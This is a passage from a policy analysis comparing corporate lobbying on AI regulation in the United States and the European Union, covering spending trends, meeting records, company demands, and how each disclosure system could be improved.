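Growth rates are safer to compare than totals because each is calculated within a single disclosure system. Large technology companies have nearly doubled their US lobbying spending since 2020, according to Fortune (2026). In the EU, the 23 biggest technology lobbies declared 58% more lobbying spending than in 2020, although LobbyControl's selection method probably exaggerates that rise.

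Business is also the largest organised group in both places. The table sets similar kinds of record against each other.

| Kind of record | US business share | EU business share |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultation on AI, without individuals | 46% of commenters, 2024 | 40% of responses, 2020 |
| Contact that officials granted | 52% of witnesses at six Senate AI hearings | 69% of meetings with commissioners' advisers in 2025, all subjects |
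| Lobbying registers | 82% of AI lobbyist-client pairs, 2025 | 47% of entries, all subjects |

The first row, which compares the EU sample of Tallberg and colleagues with the American request for comments on open-weight models, is the best match. The last row is the worst match, because the US figure counts lobbyist-client pairs and the EU figure counts organisations. In both the US and the EU, business had its smallest share where anyone could write in without an invitation, though the difference between 46% and 52% could easily be chance because there were only 21 witnesses.

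Many of the same companies lobby in both the US and the EU. American companies averaged 5.5 meetings with the European Commission between 2025 and September 2026, compared with 2.4 for European ones, according to an analysis by the Dutch news site Emerce that Kitson reports. Excluding American groups registered at a European address reduces the ratio to 1.6. Meta's registration lists Dublin as its head office, so a researcher who sorts companies by address would count it as Irish.

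The companies' demands overlap too. Amazon and Anthropic asked the White House for faster permits for energy and data centres, and Microsoft told the Commission in an email that "streamlining" permits was a "strategic priority". In both the United States and the EU, companies also want fewer or later legal duties. In the United States they seek one national standard in place of state laws, while in the EU, which already has a single AI Act, they ask to delay or loosen it. In a submission to Ireland's government, Meta also asked for a pause in implementing new digital laws.

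Much of the evidence on industry's demands in the EU reaches the public through campaign groups, and some companies dispute the groups' interpretations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Apple, Snap, TikTok and several associations rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, and that Google and Meta did not respond. Quotations from a company's own letters are stronger evidence than a campaign group's summary of them.

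### Why tactics and success rates differ

The political scientist Christine Mahoney interviewed 147 lobbyists about 49 issues in Washington and Brussels for her book *Brussels Versus the Beltway* (2008). According to From the Heart of Europe's review, *November Books 6) Brussels versus the Beltway*, Mahoney starts from the contrast that most US bills never reach a decisive vote, but once the European Commission starts work on a proposal, some form of it nearly always becomes law.

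The difference in how often bills pass can by itself produce very different lobbying success rates. Suppose a company opposes 100 AI bills in Washington and 100 in Brussels, and its lobbying has no effect. If three pass in Washington and 90 pass in Brussels, the company gets its way on 97 of the US bills and 10 of the EU bills. A count of wins would make its lobbying look far more effective in Washington.

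The same arithmetic helps explain why most of the American campaigns that Baumgartner and colleagues followed changed nothing, while in Dür and colleagues' study EU business ended up slightly worse off than it would have been with no law. Having no law is rarely a realistic outcome in Brussels, so it is usually better there to measure how far a text moved from the Commission's proposal. In the United States, researchers need to measure both whether a bill passed and how its text changed. Mahoney's *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (2007) adds that success also depends on the issue, the group and its strategy, so a comparison should match issues as well as institutions.

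Lobbyists adapt their tactics to the institutions they lobby. In the Batten School's *Politico quotes Professor Mahoney on EU Lobbying*, Mahoney says that institutions matter more than culture, and that Americans in Brussels quickly adjust to a slower, more consensual process. *The brash and the soft-spoken* (Woll, 2012) finds that campaign contributions and legal tactics are central in the United States and much less common in the EU, where umbrella business associations play a greater role. Meeting records fit this finding about associations. LobbyControl counts about 600 high-level Commission meetings since 2014 for BusinessEurope, a federation of national business groups, while LobbyFacts lists 221 for Microsoft up to early 2025. A comparison limited to individual companies will therefore miss more of the lobbying in Brussels than in Washington.

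No study of AI seems to have repeated Mahoney's design, with matched issues and interviews in both capitals. Separate research on the US and the EU mostly agrees with Mahoney's findings. Congress has passed no broad AI law and has twice failed to pass preemption, so groups on opposite sides can each claim to have blocked something. In the EU, the AI Act became law despite heavy lobbying, and companies then won a delay of parts of it.

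Lobbying on AI also provides evidence against a sharp contrast between US and EU lobbying styles. In September 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" that claimed to represent European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. In February 2025 the Meta executive Joel Kaplan said the company would seek President Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it, and a week later Mark Zuckerberg lobbied US senators against EU digital laws. Lobbying of that kind targets European law but would appear, if anywhere, in American records, so a researcher who adds up activity by city would count it toward the US total.

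### What each system could copy

The most useful measure the United States could adopt is a public list of lobbying meetings. LobbyFacts shows that Meta discussed the AI Act with an adviser to Commission vice-president Věra Jourová on December 1, 2023, a week before negotiators reached a deal on it. A US lobbying report would show only that Meta had contacted an agency or a chamber during the quarter. A US list would also give researchers the second source needed to estimate unreported lobbying with the capture-recapture method.

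The EU lists have faults that an American version should avoid. LobbyFacts warns that some meetings appear twice, apparently because the Commission edits an entry after publishing it. For example, one of Microsoft's meetings in Davos on January 17, 2024 is listed twice with the same subject. Another meeting's subject is given only as "Will follow". A fixed identification number for each meeting and a required subject would solve both problems. Reporting by members of the Parliament is also uneven. Euronews reported that by June 2025, 90 of the 720 members had not declared a single meeting since taking office.

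The EU could adopt the American quarterly reporting schedule, the legal duty to report and the requirement to name lobbyists. Under the current system, a company's spending to influence the Digital Omnibus before its publication in November 2025 is reported only as part of an annual total. Quarterly reports with bill numbers would show when the company began to lobby on it. The EU publishes the names only of lobbyists with Parliament access badges, who made up 7 of the 41 lobbyists in Meta's entry. Narrower spending ranges are also practical, since Germany's register already uses steps of €10,000.

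American reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the amount spent on each, so adopting the same format in the EU would not show how much a company spent on AI. Both systems would have to require filers to report an amount for each bill or proposal.
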